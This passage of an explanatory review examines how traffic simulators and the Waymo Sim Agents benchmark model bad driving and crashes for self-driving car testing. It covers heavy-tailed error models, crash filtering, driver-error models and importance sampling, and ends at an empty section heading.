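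Under a standard bell curve, only about one residual in 1.7 million lies beyond five. On average across the datasets, the real share was about 70,000 times as high. The power law overstated this share only slightly. The Laplace and Student's t distributions, which also have heavier tails than the bell curve, understated it by factors of roughly 4 to 27. The comparison somewhat favors the power law, because the team fitted the power law's constants to each dataset but used the other distributions in standard form.

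### What the factor of 70,000 measures

A rate 70,000 times one in 1.7 million is about 4%. A driver who drew a new residual every 0.2 seconds would therefore exceed five standard deviations about once every five seconds, too often for these to be rare emergencies. The network estimates this standard deviation, and its estimate seems much too small. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most 4% of any distribution can lie five or more true standard deviations from its mean. In one of the cruise control datasets, the reported ratio implies that 30% of residuals lie more than five estimated standard deviations from the mean.

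The fitted law has the same problem. With $a = 5$ and $k = -0.21$, its standard deviation is about 2.2, but it would be 1 if the network had estimated the spread correctly. A bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.2 puts 2.3% of residuals beyond five, compared with 3.7% under the fitted law. Most of the factor of 70,000 therefore comes from the network underestimating the spread, and only a little from the shape of the bell curve.

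The shape of the distribution matters more for larger residuals. The law puts about one residual in 190 beyond ten, while the wider bell curve puts about one in 190,000 there. That is a good reason to want a heavier tail, but a modeler who corrected the standard deviation first would find a much smaller gap at five.

### Do the simulated crash rates support the law?

Chen and colleagues also tested the power law in simulated traffic. They started from scenes recorded on German highways and, at every step, drew each car's acceleration from either the bell curve or the power law. The bell curve produced no crashes in 35.3 million miles, while the power law produced 3.1 per million miles, compared with a real-world benchmark of about 2. For automated cars based on Waymo data, the power law produced 1.3 crashes per million miles, compared with a reference range of 0.6 to 1.0. The team stresses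 that the power law needed no correction afterward, unlike NeuralNDE, an earlier simulator that kept only some of the collisions its driver model produced.

With the bell curve, there were no crashes in 35.3 million miles, while a rate of 2 crashes per million miles would give about 70. This is strong evidence against the narrow bell curve, which used the network's own standard deviation, but a wider one was not tried.

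The evidence for the power law is much weaker. The paper's test statistics imply that the human-driver rate comes from about 1.3 million miles and only about four crashes. With so few, the model's underlying rate could be anywhere from about 0.9 to 8 crashes per million miles. The rate for automated cars seems to come from about eight crashes. The team reports that in simulation, automated cars crashed significantly less often than human drivers, as real ones do, but there were too few crashes to establish that.

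The benchmark is also a poor match for the simulation because it comes from US national statistics, which cover every kind of road, while the simulated drivers were on German highways without intersections. A model that reproduced highway driving perfectly should probably crash less often than the US average.

A simulator could match real crash rates exactly and still have crashes happen for the wrong reasons. In this simulator, a driver's mistake is a sudden, random change in acceleration. In the errorable model, a distracted driver fails to respond to a car that is slowing down. A warning that gives the driver an extra second might prevent crashes caused by distraction but not those caused by random acceleration.

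### Drivers with styles

*Diverse Human Driving Vehicle Simulation in Background Traffic for Autonomous Driving Tests* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents HDSim, a simulator that makes drivers misjudge what they see. Each simulated driver is an existing automated driving program that works from a top-down picture of the road, and a language model writes code that distorts the picture. An aggressive driver sees the car in front as farther away than it is, and a drunk driver sees straight lane markings as curved. A driver's personality stays the same throughout the simulation, while fatigue and drunkenness change periodically and distraction occurs at random.

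The team reports that HDSim exposes up to 68% more failures in driving systems than baseline traffic, in which all 30 background cars drove in the "normal" style with an undistorted picture. The 68% seems to be the largest fall in a driving score, not a count of failures. The score combines progress along the route with penalties for infractions. When all 30 cars became aggressive, the score of one system, AIM, fell by 67.6%. In the same test, InterFuser's score fell to 45.5, from a perfect 100 in normal traffic.

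Real cities have a mix of drivers, not only aggressive ones. In mixed traffic, AIM's score fell by 24.5%, but even this mixture was extreme because it included no normal drivers. A third were aggressive and drunk, a third were tired and distracted, and the rest were cautious but distracted. The team chose these combinations for their high risk.

Finding more failures can't show that simulated traffic is more realistic, because a tester can always find more by making the drivers worse. For example, a simulated driver who steered straight at the test vehicle would easily produce more failures than HDSim.

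Li, Wu and colleagues do offer separate evidence of realism. Five people sorted 3,901 real trajectories into driving styles, and the team trained classifiers on their labels. The classifiers identified HDSim's aggressive and cautious drivers with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of about 98 out of 100, but scored 73 on tired drivers and 45 on distracted ones. The team didn't run this test on drunk drivers. They also matched three simulated crashes to real crash reports. This suggests that some of the simulated behavior resembles real behavior, but not that it occurs as often as it does on real roads.

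In the error formula for clean tests, HDSim helps estimate $b$, the failure rate among people who misbehave, but not $e$, their share of the population. It is still a useful stress test. In one of the three matched crashes, the vehicle under test brakes abruptly and a tired driver hits it from behind. If the Intelligent Driver Model had controlled the car behind, the same braking would probably not have caused a crash.

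### Recordings that never yield

Many testers use simpler traffic. In nuPlan, a benchmark for self-driving software described in *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), simulated cars either replay their recorded movements or follow the Intelligent Driver Model along the center of their lane. The designers didn't make pedestrians and cyclists react, because "their behavior is often uncooperative and thus hard to model".

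Replayed and rule-following traffic tend to err in opposite directions. A replayed driver never yields, even to a car directly ahead, while a rule-following driver almost always brakes in time. *AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference with four driving systems in 656 pairs of simulations. One simulation in each pair used replayed cars. In the other, cars followed their recordings until something blocked them, then braked according to the Intelligent Driver Model.

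With replay, 195 runs ended in a collision that wasn't the tested car's fault, compared with only 9 with reactive traffic. Nearly all of the replay collisions were rear-end crashes, and only 6% followed hard braking by the tested car. In most cases the tested car had departed from what the recorded car did, and the car behind kept following its recorded path. Collisions that were the tested car's fault rose from 113 with replay to 139 with reactive traffic, but this difference could be due to chance.

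A real driver behind a car that slows unexpectedly will usually brake, but not always, so the realistic number of these rear-end crashes is probably between 9 and 195. Li, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested whether their reactive traffic matches real driving. When they replaced that traffic with a few cars following the Intelligent Driver Model, one system's score rose from 0.44 to 0.59. This also left fewer cars on the road, so better-behaved drivers don't account for the whole increase.

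Rule-based drivers can be hard to deal with, however. The Intelligent Driver Model responds only to the car in front, so it copes poorly with cars crossing its path. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reports that these drivers often behave uncooperatively at junctions. When the team replaced them with drivers controlled by a neural network trained on recorded driving, the tested car's collision rate fell from 2.33% to 1.45%, even though the learned drivers collided with one another more often.

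The choice of traffic may also affect how different kinds of driving software compare. Peng and colleagues tested rule-based, learned and hybrid planners in both rule-based and learned traffic. They report that learned planners' strengths in complex situations showed more clearly in learned traffic. Rule-based traffic may have obscured those strengths, but a learned planner may also have an easier time among drivers that learned from similar recordings.

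## Should a realism score reward a simulated driver for colliding?

Researchers who train simulated drivers on recordings often compare them on a public benchmark, the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. Entrants receive one second of a recorded traffic scene and simulate the next eight seconds 32 times, moving every car, cyclist and pedestrian in it. The benchmark scores how well those 32 simulations fit what happened in the recording. If two cars collided in the recording, an entrant can lose points because its simulated drivers avoided the crash.

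### How the score works

In the 2023 version, Montali and colleagues took nine measurements of each road user. Four describe its motion: speed, acceleration, angular speed, and angular acceleration. Three concern other road users: the distance to the nearest one, the time until a collision at current speeds, and whether a collision occurred. The last two are the distance to the road edge and whether the road user left the road.

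For each measurement, the evaluator makes a histogram of the values in the 32 simulated futures. It then looks up the recorded value, and the share of the histogram in that bin is the value's likelihood. Speed and similar quantities change from moment to moment, so the evaluator pools all the time steps into one histogram and takes the geometric mean of the likelihoods $p_t$ of the $T$ recorded values:

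$$m = \exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_t\right)$$

The benchmark averages $m$ over road users and scenes, and the final score is a weighted average of the nine results. In 2023, collisions and road departures counted double "in the interest of promoting safety", so together they made up 36% of the score. *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, Cornelisse's critique of the benchmark, gives their weights as 25% each.

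Even a perfect copy of the recording doesn't score 1. If a car stands still for half the scene and then drives at a steady 10 m/s, half of its histogram is at each speed, so every recorded value has a likelihood of 0.5. When Montali and colleagues scored 32 copies of each recording, they got 0.722. Pooling also means the score ignores timing. A simulated car that drives first and then stops gets the same speed score as one that stands still first and then drives, as in the recording.

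### A recording with a collision and one without

For collisions, each simulated future counts as a yes or a no. The evaluator adds a small constant to both counts, 0.1 according to the 2023 paper, so that no outcome has zero probability. If a road user collides in $k$ of the 32 futures, the likelihood of a recorded collision is $(k+0.1)/32.2$, and the likelihood of a recording without one is the rest:

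| Futures with a collision | Likelihood if the recording has no collision | Likelihood if the recording has one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 32 | 0.997 | 0.003 |
| 1 of 32 | 0.966 | 0.034 |
| 16 of 32 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 32 of 32 | 0.003 | 0.997 |

(The published results give copied recordings a collision likelihood of 1.000, so the constant in use may be smaller.)

A simulated driver who never collides gets nearly full marks for the first recording and almost nothing for the second. It might seem that the best strategy is to collide as often as people do, but it isn't. Suppose that 2 of every 100 similar scenes contain a collision, and nothing in the opening second shows which ones. A driver who collides in a share $p$ of futures has an average likelihood of about

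$$0.02\,p + 0.98\,(1-p)$$

This is highest at $p = 0$. A simulated driver that never collides scores 0.98, while one that collides 2% of the time, as people do in this example, scores 0.961. The likelihood of a whole record peaks at the true rate because it multiplies the probabilities of all the outcomes. The benchmark instead averages likelihoods across scenes, so a few zeros lower the score only slightly.

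An entrant generally scores best by colliding only when a collision is more likely than not. At a 25% weight, the faithful driver in this example loses about 0.005 points overall, which is more than the gap between the best published scores. *AutoWorld* (2026), which trains simulated drivers by imitation alone, reports 0.7865 for its own method and 0.7857 for a rival.

### Why entrants remove collisions

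Several teams in the 2023 competition designed their programs to avoid collisions. One searched for combinations of predicted paths that don't cross. Another checked each simulated future for collisions and generated a new one if it found any. Montali and colleagues acknowledged that people prefer futures without collisions, but warned that avoiding them could amount to "trimming the tail of the distribution". Distracted drivers exist, and a poor self-driving system should sometimes crash into them in simulation.

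Discarding futures after the fact can also hide the tested vehicle's mistakes. Suppose the vehicle pulls out in front of a truck, and in some futures the truck hits it. A program that discards those futures keeps only the ones where the truck was far enough back. Montali and colleagues warn that this gives a "misleadingly optimistic view" of the vehicle.

Montali and colleagues suggested that so many teams minimized collisions either because the dataset contained few of them or because the metrics were "limited in some way". Both explanations seem right. The metrics are limited by averaging, and the test set probably contains very few real crashes, or none. At 30 mph, a car covers about 0.07 miles in eight seconds, so ten cars in each of the 44,520 test scenes would cover about 30,000 miles. At the US rate of 206 crashes per 100 million miles, we would expect them to have 0.06 crashes.

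### Collisions that never happened

The recordings nevertheless contain many apparent collisions. Cornelisse sampled 5,000 training scenes and found apparent collisions in 4.2% of trajectories and apparent road departures in 16.3%. These figures cover only the road users that Waymo selects for prediction, whose labels should be cleaner than average.

Cornelisse considers the collisions almost certainly labeling errors, because the dataset shows ordinary driving. The rate supports this, since people would crash about once every three minutes if 4.2% of eight-second trajectories contained a real collision. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* reports collisions for only 0.56% of all moving road users in a sample of validation scenes, but that would still mean a crash every 24 minutes. The road departures are harder to judge, because a real driver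 may clip a curb or turn into a driveway that the map leaves out.

Some false collisions occur because the evaluator represents cars as boxes. Two boxes can overlap at the corners when the real cars, which have rounded corners, don't touch. According to its *Sim Agents (v0)* page, Waymo improved its collision and off-road calculations in December 2023. The current rules, on Waymo's *Sim Agents* page, describe a later change from boxes to capsules, which fit real shapes better. Neither change corrects false collisions caused by sensors recording a car in the wrong place.

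Labeling errors can also be easier to predict than real crashes. If the boxes around two parked cars already overlap in the first second, a model can learn that they will keep overlapping and earn points for reproducing the error. A driver about to look down at a phone gives no such clue. The score can therefore reward a model for copying a faulty label and penalize it for including distracted drivers at a realistic rate.

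*SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) independently reports examples of the problem. In some scenes, sensor noise made the recorded cars appear to collide, and simulated drivers who avoided each other got low collision scores. In another, the recorded car turned into a parking lot, and the simulated car, which drove straight on and stayed on the road, got a low map score.

A recording can be misleading even when every position in it is correct. In one scene from *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling*, a car slows down, probably for something the recording vehicle couldn't see, and drops out of the record after about four seconds. One simulator copied the slowing and stopped the car in the middle of an empty road, where the simulated driver had no reason to brake. That version scored 0.612, while a modified version that drove on scored 0.510.

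### A perfect driver with a poor score

Cornelisse then asked how the benchmark would score someone who drives exactly like the recorded people but never makes a mistake. To find out, Cornelisse copied the recorded trajectories from 5,000 scenes and set every collision and road-departure indicator to zero. This "superhuman" policy scored only 0.72, which would have put it 35th of 36 on the leaderboard. (Its resemblance to the 0.722 from 2023 is a coincidence, since the scenes and the weights differ.)

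The same post gives 0.82 as the highest achievable score, but that figure comes from a cleaned dataset with no collisions or road departures. The gap of 0.10 is therefore not the price of driving perfectly. A rough estimate of that price is the weight of the two measurements times the share of trajectories in which the perfect driver disagrees with the recording:

$$0.25 \times 0.042 + 0.25 \times 0.163 \approx 0.05$$

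About four fifths of this comes from road departures. The leaderboard position is only a loose comparison, because entrants drive in different scenes and the leaderboard includes a red-light measurement. A loss of 0.05 would still matter in a competition where thousandths separate the leaders.

A second experiment shows that the score is a crude measure of severity. Starting from the cleaned recordings, Cornelisse added one collision to each of the 32 futures, and the score fell from 0.82 to 0.57, a drop equal to the full 25% weight given to collisions. Adding a collision at every time step of a single future hardly changed the score, because that still counts as one future with a collision.

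Cornelisse recommends separating safety from realism and treating collisions and road departures as things a simulated driver in ordinary traffic must not do. For this dataset, that is a better rule than matching the labels, because nearly all the collisions it would remove are false. Estimating a vehicle's crash risk still requires simulated drivers that make realistic human errors and sometimes crash, but those errors have to come from a source that contains them.

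### The case for drivers who behave as intended

Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) argue in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* that a simulated driver should above all do what the tester intends. In a test of ordinary traffic, it should drive normally, so that the tester can change one thing at a time, such as the weather. In a stress test, it should reliably create near-collisions. Unpredictable crashes make a simulated driver less useful for both kinds of test.

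Suppose a company runs 10,000 scenes, and its vehicle causes a collision in ten of them. If the simulated drivers' errors also cause collisions in 5% of scenes, engineers have to sort through about 500 other crashes to find those ten. Two versions of the vehicle's software may also appear to differ only because the simulated drivers happened to crash more often around one of them.

The 5% collision rate is realistic for simulated drivers. Cornelisse and colleagues report that the top two entries in the 2024 challenge collided in 5–6% of scenarios and left the road in 6–12%. Most of these failures presumably come from errors that accumulate as the models imitate people, not from what the recorded people did.

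Their own drivers learned by self-play, practicing against copies of themselves with a reward for reaching a destination and penalties for collisions and leaving the road. In 10,000 new scenes, on average 0.44% of the drivers in a scene collided and 0.31% left the road. The team calls this at least a fifteenfold improvement on the best imitation models. That comparison may be too generous if the imitation models' figures count scenes rather than drivers, because about 9% of the self-play scenes contained at least one failure, including drivers who didn't reach their destination. The self-play drivers still crashed about once every 30 minutes, far more often than people do, and the team says it is unclear how closely they resemble real road users.

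This argument only partly conflicts with the organizers' warning, because both sides want some simulated drivers to cause danger. Montali and colleagues want them mixed into traffic as they are in real life, while Cornelisse and colleagues would put them in a separate test. Separate tests make each failure easier to explain, but they don't give an overall crash rate because, as with HDSim, the share of dangerous drivers is unknown. A company needs that rate to decide whether its cars are safe enough for a city, though a developer looking for a software fault may not need it.

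### What a collision penalty costs

Peng, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Agent Behaviors with RL Fine-tuning for Autonomous Driving*, measured what happens when developers penalize collisions in a model that has already learned by imitation. They let the model drive, and at each step gave it the reward

$$r = -d - \lambda c$$

where $d$ is the distance from the recorded position, $c$ is 1 during a collision and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. For the smaller of their two models, the results were:

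| Training | Collision score | Overall score | Average distance from recorded path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.544 | 0.490 | 6.33 m |
| Fine-tuned, $\lambda = 0$ | 0.834 | 0.590 | 2.41 m |
| Fine-tuned, $\lambda = 2$ | 0.863 | 0.597 | 2.44 m |
| Fine-tuned, $\lambda = 5$ | 0.844 | 0.595 | 2.84 m |
| Fine-tuned, $\lambda = 10$ | 0.831 | 0.594 | 3.06 m |

Most of the improvement came without any collision penalty. By practicing driving, the model learned to correct its own small errors, which eliminated many of its collisions. A penalty of 2 improved the collision score a little more but reduced accuracy by 3 centimeters. With a penalty of 10, the drivers ended up 65 centimeters further from the recorded paths than with no penalty, and the collision score was slightly worse. The team suggests that collisions are too rare and noisy a signal to learn from, whereas distance from the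 recorded path gives feedback at every step.

A model that learns only from penalties can avoid them by driving in ways humans don't. Zhang and colleagues found that theirs slowed down. Self-play drivers also lose realism points for driving unlike humans. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), pure self-play scored 0.68 on the Waymo benchmark, and adding some human data raised this to 0.725. An imitation model scored 0.755 despite colliding more. The pure self-play drivers did especially badly on speed and acceleration, so their low score doesn't show that the benchmark penalized them for safety.

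The realism score can also fall because the simulated futures become less varied. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* describes a filter that steers simulated drivers away from collisions and violations. The filter cut the share of scenes with a collision from 15.7% to 10.8%, closer to the 5.2% in the recordings, but the realism score fell from 0.765 to 0.719. The paper attributes the fall to a conflict between matching recordings and behaving sensibly, but its figures suggest another cause, a loss of variety. The average simulated future moved closer to the recorded path, from 3.88 to 3.55 meters away, while the best of the 32 futures moved further from it, from 1.99 to 3.34 meters. With the filter, the best future is barely better than the average one, so the 32 must be nearly alike, and Montali and colleagues found that the benchmark rewards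 diverse futures.

It is unclear whether better-behaved simulated drivers make better tests. Peng, Luo and colleagues used simulated traffic to rank 64 driving programs and compared the rankings with those from replayed traffic. They count closer agreement with replay as an improvement, but fine-tuning raised the rank correlation only slightly, from 0.859 to 0.865 for the smaller model and from 0.845 to 0.866 for the larger. Chang and colleagues ran a similar comparison and took lower agreement as a sign of realism, reasoning that replayed cars don't react. Without results from real roads, neither comparison can show which traffic ranks the programs correctly.

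### Red lights and the current rules

The 2023 score did not cover traffic signals, but the 2025 version, which the leaderboard still uses, also measures whether a vehicle ran a red light. Waymo scores this as a likelihood, as it does collisions, so running the light raises a simulated driver's score if the recorded driver also ran it and lowers the score if the recorded driver stopped. By the same arithmetic as before, the best strategy is to stop unless, given the opening second, the recorded driver more likely than not ran the light.

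Older entries have no red-light score, so *RLFTSim* (2026), which trains simulated drivers with the benchmark's own score as the reward, gives each of them a perfect 1 on that measurement. This puts the totals on the same scale, but favors any older model that ran red lights when the recorded drivers didn't.

Waymo is holding no formal competitions in 2026, according to its *Challenges* page, but the leaderboards still accept three test-set submissions per entrant every 30 days. Researchers are still using the 2025 score. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) reports 0.7145 for its own model and 0.7855 for a leading one. It attributes most of the gap to collisions and road departures, caused by errors that build up over the eight-second simulation.

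Some 2026 evaluations report violation rates alongside the likelihood score. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* uses the stricter check, which also counts waiting at a green light as a violation, and its filter reduced the share of scenes with a violation from 36.5% to 26.6%. The recordings of human drivers fail the same check in 20.7% of scenes. Some of those drivers were probably slow to notice the green, while others may have been waiting for a pedestrian, or the signal may have been mislabeled. A simulator that never failed the check would therefore leave out some ordinary human driving along with the errors.

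## How can a traffic simulator contain the right amount of bad driving?

Simulated drivers that learn from recordings often crash far more than people do, because their small errors add up. This is the opposite of the Intelligent Driver Model's fault. An eight-second benchmark ends before many of those errors lead to a crash.

In *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators*, Liang (2025) ran three simulators for 60 seconds instead. Two of them, TrafficBots and SMART, are learned from data, and SMART had the best eight-second score in the comparison. The third, SUMO, is a widely used open-source simulator with handwritten driving rules.

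| Simulator | Collision rate | Off-road rate |
|---|---|---|
| TrafficBots | 25.1% | 15.3% |
| SMART | 0.35% | 2.06% |
| SUMO | 0.47% | 0.73% |

TrafficBots is a severe example of the problem. SMART collided slightly less often than SUMO but left the road almost three times as often. Liang also shows a scene in which SMART's left-turning cars fail to yield to oncoming traffic, and several collide in the middle of the intersection.

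Even the low rates are far above human crash rates. If the rates are shares of road users, SMART's drivers collide about once every five hours, while people driving at 30 mph would crash about once every 16,000 hours at the average US crash rate. SUMO's rate isn't realistic either, and its collisions don't come from the mistakes people make.

### Deciding which crashes to keep

One solution is to let a learned model drive and prevent most, but not all, of its crashes. Yan, Zou and colleagues did this with NeuralNDE, a simulator described in *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (2023). They used vehicle tracks from roadside sensors to model a two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor that has the fourth-highest crash rate in Michigan.

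NeuralNDE moves traffic forward in steps of 0.4 seconds. At each step, a behavior network takes the last two seconds of every vehicle's movement and predicts a bell curve for each vehicle's next position. The simulator draws a position from each curve. The behavior network learned mainly by imitation, with help from a second network trained to distinguish simulated tracks from real ones.

A program called the conflict critic then checks whether any vehicles would overlap in their new positions. If none would, the step goes ahead. If two would, the critic identifies the type of crash, such as a sideswipe or a rear-end collision, and lets it happen with a probability set for that type. If the crash happens, the run ends.

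If the critic rejects the crash, a safety mapping network corrects the vehicles' movements. The correction is meant to be the smallest one that avoids the crash. The network learned from a simple physical rule that pushes two vehicles apart along each vehicle's direction of travel, as if they repelled each other.

The critic is necessary because a driver makes so many decisions. Real drivers crashed 1.21 times per 10,000 km in this roundabout. At 30 km/h, that is one crash in about 2.5 million steps, so a network that made an error that causes a crash once in 100,000 steps would crash 25 times as often as real drivers. The recordings contain too few crashes for a network to learn that precision. Yan and colleagues report that the safety mapping network reduced the error in the crash rate by several orders of magnitude.

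To set the acceptance probabilities, they first used a single value for all crash types. They ran the simulator, compared its crash rate $c$ with the real rate $c^*$, and updated the acceptance probability $p$:

$$p_{\text{new}} = p_{\text{old}} \cdot \frac{c^*}{c}$$

For example, if the simulator accepts 10% of predicted crashes and produces crashes at ten times the real rate, the next acceptance rate is 1%. The researchers repeated this until the simulated and real crash rates were close, then adjusted each crash type separately. If sideswipes made up half of the simulated crashes but only a quarter of the real ones, the simulator would accept them half as often.

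In about 15,000 simulated hours, NeuralNDE produced 1.25 crashes per 10,000 km, compared with 1.21 in real traffic. The real rate equals 195 crashes per million miles, almost 100 times the US average, because the roundabout has many conflicts in a short distance. A tester who used the national average for this roundabout would make the simulated traffic much too safe.

### What a fitted crash rate can show

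The match between 1.25 and 1.21 is weak evidence that the simulated drivers resemble people, because Yan and colleagues adjusted the acceptance probability until the rates matched. A much worse behavior network could have reached the same figure with a lower acceptance probability. They also fitted the mix of crash types to police records, so that match is weak evidence too.

Crash severity is a fairer test because the team did not fit it. They estimated each simulated crash's severity from the sudden change in the vehicles' speed, and the distribution resembled the one in five years of police reports. This suggests that the simulated drivers crash at roughly the right speeds. The evidence isn't entirely independent, though, because the team had already fitted the types of crash, and some types are more severe than others.

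The simulator also reproduced near misses, which the team measured by the distance between vehicles less than 10 meters apart and by post-encroachment time, the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another arriving there. The simulator was not fitted to either measure. But cars in a busy roundabout are often within 10 meters of each other without any danger, so the distance comparison probably reflects ordinary traffic more than near misses.

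A fitted acceptance probability may also become wrong once a self-driving car joins the traffic. It comes from crashes between human drivers, and Yan and colleagues note that people may drive differently around an automated vehicle. The safety mapping network's corrections may also be unrealistic. If the self-driving car brakes for a shadow, the network could correct the driver behind it and prevent a crash 0.4 seconds before impact, when a real driver would have no time to react. Montali and colleagues' warning about discarded simulations also applies here.

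### Giving drivers a reason to crash

A builder can give simulated drivers the weaknesses that cause crashes, as the errorable driver model did in 2008, instead of filtering the crashes. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a version for whole streets, developed at the University of Michigan. At each moment, every simulated driver has a small chance of overlooking one of the six nearest road users for a while. The driver otherwise behaves normally, whereas the shifted power law makes a car's acceleration suddenly extreme. The oversight can cause a dangerous cut-in, a left turn across traffic or a failure to yield at a roundabout.

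The team bases the model on crash research that attributes about 41% of crashes to recognition errors, 33% to decision errors, 11% to performance errors and 7% to sleep. Overlooking a neighbor is a natural way to represent recognition errors, but a less convincing way to represent a driver who sees the other car and decides to race it, or one who loses control on a bend.

To match real crash records, Liu and colleagues multiply the probability of each error $i$ by a factor $I_i$. If $A_{k,i}$ is the contribution of error $i$ to crashes of type $k$, the predicted frequency of that type is

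$$\hat R_k = \sum_i A_{k,i} I_i$$

A program chooses the factors that bring these predictions closest to the recorded frequencies. In the formula, doubling an error's probability doubles the crashes it causes. This is only approximately true, so each round can at most double or halve the probability. The team then reruns the simulation and adjusts the probabilities again.

In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, the simulated traffic had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. As with NeuralNDE, the close match mainly shows that the calibration worked. The statewide rate is also a questionable target, because the simulated streets copy Mcity, a test track with six signalized intersections and three roundabouts, and city streets like these may well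 have more crashes per mile than the state as a whole.

A more basic difficulty is that a crash rate doesn't reveal how often people make mistakes, because other drivers often prevent the crash. Consider two simulators that both match the human rate of 3 crashes per million miles:

| | Errors per million miles | Share that a human driver fails to avoid | Human crashes per million miles | Crashes for a car that fails to avoid half |
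|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator 1 | 30 | 10% | 3 | 15 |
| Simulator 2 | 300 | 1% | 3 | 150 |

The simulators give the same results for human drivers, but their results for the self-driving car differ by a factor of ten. To choose between them, a builder needs to know how often drivers make errors that end harmlessly. Good near-miss data could provide this, so they would be more useful than a more precise crash rate.

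A model of causes does have an advantage over a filter. When a simulated driver overlooks the self-driving car, the car can still brake or steer away, so whether they crash depends on the car's own driving rather than on a critic that allows or blocks the crash at the last moment.

### Three seconds of inattention in Berlin

Leich, Nippold and Wagner (2026), in *Reproducing Weekly Crash Patterns Using a Minimalist Driver Error Model*, tried a much simpler cause. They simulated Schlesisches Tor, one of Berlin's most crash-prone intersections, in SUMO and gave some road users a three-second "blackout", during which they kept their speed and didn't respond to signals or other traffic. Each car entering the area had a 4.7% chance of a blackout, each truck 1.6% and each bicycle 0.5%.

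The simulated crashes peaked in the morning and evening on weekdays and were more evenly spread on weekends, like the real crashes in 24 years of police records. This is limited support for the blackout model, because almost any random error would produce similar peaks. Drivers who black out equally often at all hours will crash more when there are more cars on the road.

The statistics are weaker still. Leich and colleagues treat a p-value of 0.001 as a sign that the hourly patterns agree, although such a low value normally indicates a difference. (With thousands of crashes, the test can detect differences too small to matter, so it doesn't show that the patterns are far apart either.)

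The simulation's mix of crashes was clearly wrong. Police recorded about as many rear-end crashes (5,233) as turning and crossing crashes (5,210). The simulation produced more than twice as many rear-end crashes (18,849) as turning and crossing crashes (8,880). The team compressed time to obtain enough crashes, so the totals aren't comparable, but the proportions should be.

The simulation also produced too many crashes where vehicles turn and too few at pedestrian crossings. Leich and colleagues suggest that real drivers may make fewer errors during a difficult turn, while the simulated ones black out as often there as anywhere else. They also simplified pedestrians, who in reality hesitate or cross on red. They say the model isn't meant to predict absolute safety. It could still help a city compare two layouts of an intersection, as long as pedestrian behavior doesn't affect which layout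 is better.

### Testing rare misbehavior often

The right amount of bad driving is very small, so a simulator that contains it produces few crashes. If people crash three times per million miles, a tester must simulate many millions of miles to measure the crash rate of a car that drives as well as they do. Importance sampling reduces the miles needed by making dangerous behavior more common in the test and then giving each crash less weight to compensate.

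Let $p(x)$ be the probability of trip $x$ in normal traffic and $q(x)$ its probability in the test. Let $f(x)$ be 1 if the self-driving car crashes on that trip and 0 if it doesn't. The true crash rate is then

$$\sum_x p(x)\,f(x) = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,f(x)$$

The two sides are equal because the right-hand side only multiplies and divides by $q(x)$. The right-hand side is also the average of $f(x)$ times the weight $w(x) = p(x)/q(x)$ over trips drawn from the test. A tester who runs $n$ trips can therefore estimate the true crash rate by adding up the weights of the trips that crashed and dividing by $n$.

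For example, a dangerous cut-in occurs on 1 trip in 10,000, and the tester simulates it on 1 trip in 10. The weight of each trip with a cut-in is $0.0001/0.1 = 0.001$. If the car crashes on five such trips out of 1,000, the estimate is

$$\frac{5 \times 0.001}{1000} = 0.000005$$

or 5 crashes per million trips. A test in normal traffic would need about a million trips to produce those five crashes.

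With only five crashes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 12 per million. The test also provides very little information about crashes without a cut-in. About 900 of the 1,000 trips had no cut-in, and each of those has a weight of $0.9999/0.9$, or about 1.1, so one crash among them would raise the estimate from 5 to over 1,100 per million. Having no crashes in 900 trips is compatible with a rate of up to about 1 in 300, so the 5 per million is an estimate only of crashes caused by cut-ins.

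The weights also can't correct a mistake in $p(x)$, because importance sampling only estimates the rate the original simulator would produce in a very long test. If real drivers cut in twice as often as the simulator's builder thinks, the true rate is 10 per million, but the estimate will still be about 5.

### Why only one car misbehaves at a time

A real trip contains thousands of decisions by other drivers, and the weight of a trip is the product of the ratios for every altered decision:

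$$w = \prod_k \frac{p(u_k \mid s_k)}{q(u_k \mid s_k)}$$

Here $u_k$ is what a driver does in situation $s_k$. Altering too many decisions makes the weights extremely uneven, so a few trips dominate the result. If each altered decision raises the average squared weight by 10%, a hundred of them multiply it by almost 14,000.

Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, solve this by having most cars drive naturally most of the time and making a selected car perform a dangerous move only at selected moments. They argue that this is enough because most serious crashes involve few cars. In the US in 2018, about 91.5% of fatal traffic injuries occurred in crashes with one or two vehicles.

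The Michigan team uses the same method for city streets. At each moment, the program considers what every nearby driver might do and gives each action a score:

$$\text{criticality} = P(\text{a person does this}) \times P(\text{it leads to a crash})$$

A common but harmless move scores low, and so does a deadly one that people almost never make. The method adds up the scores for each driver and selects the driver with the highest total. It makes the critical actions more likely for that driver alone and records the weight.

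To estimate the second probability, the program needs a model of how the self-driving car will respond, and testers usually don't have one. They substitute a model of a human driver, so the test can miss the real car's faults, as Yang and colleagues found with an overly cautious stand-in.

The first probability has a limit too, because the program never selects an action that the natural model rules out. In the 2021 highway simulator, drivers could brake at up to 4 m/s², but an emergency stop can be much harder. A self-driving car that follows too closely might pass this test because the simulated driver ahead can't brake that hard.

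### Three crashes in 1,000 miles

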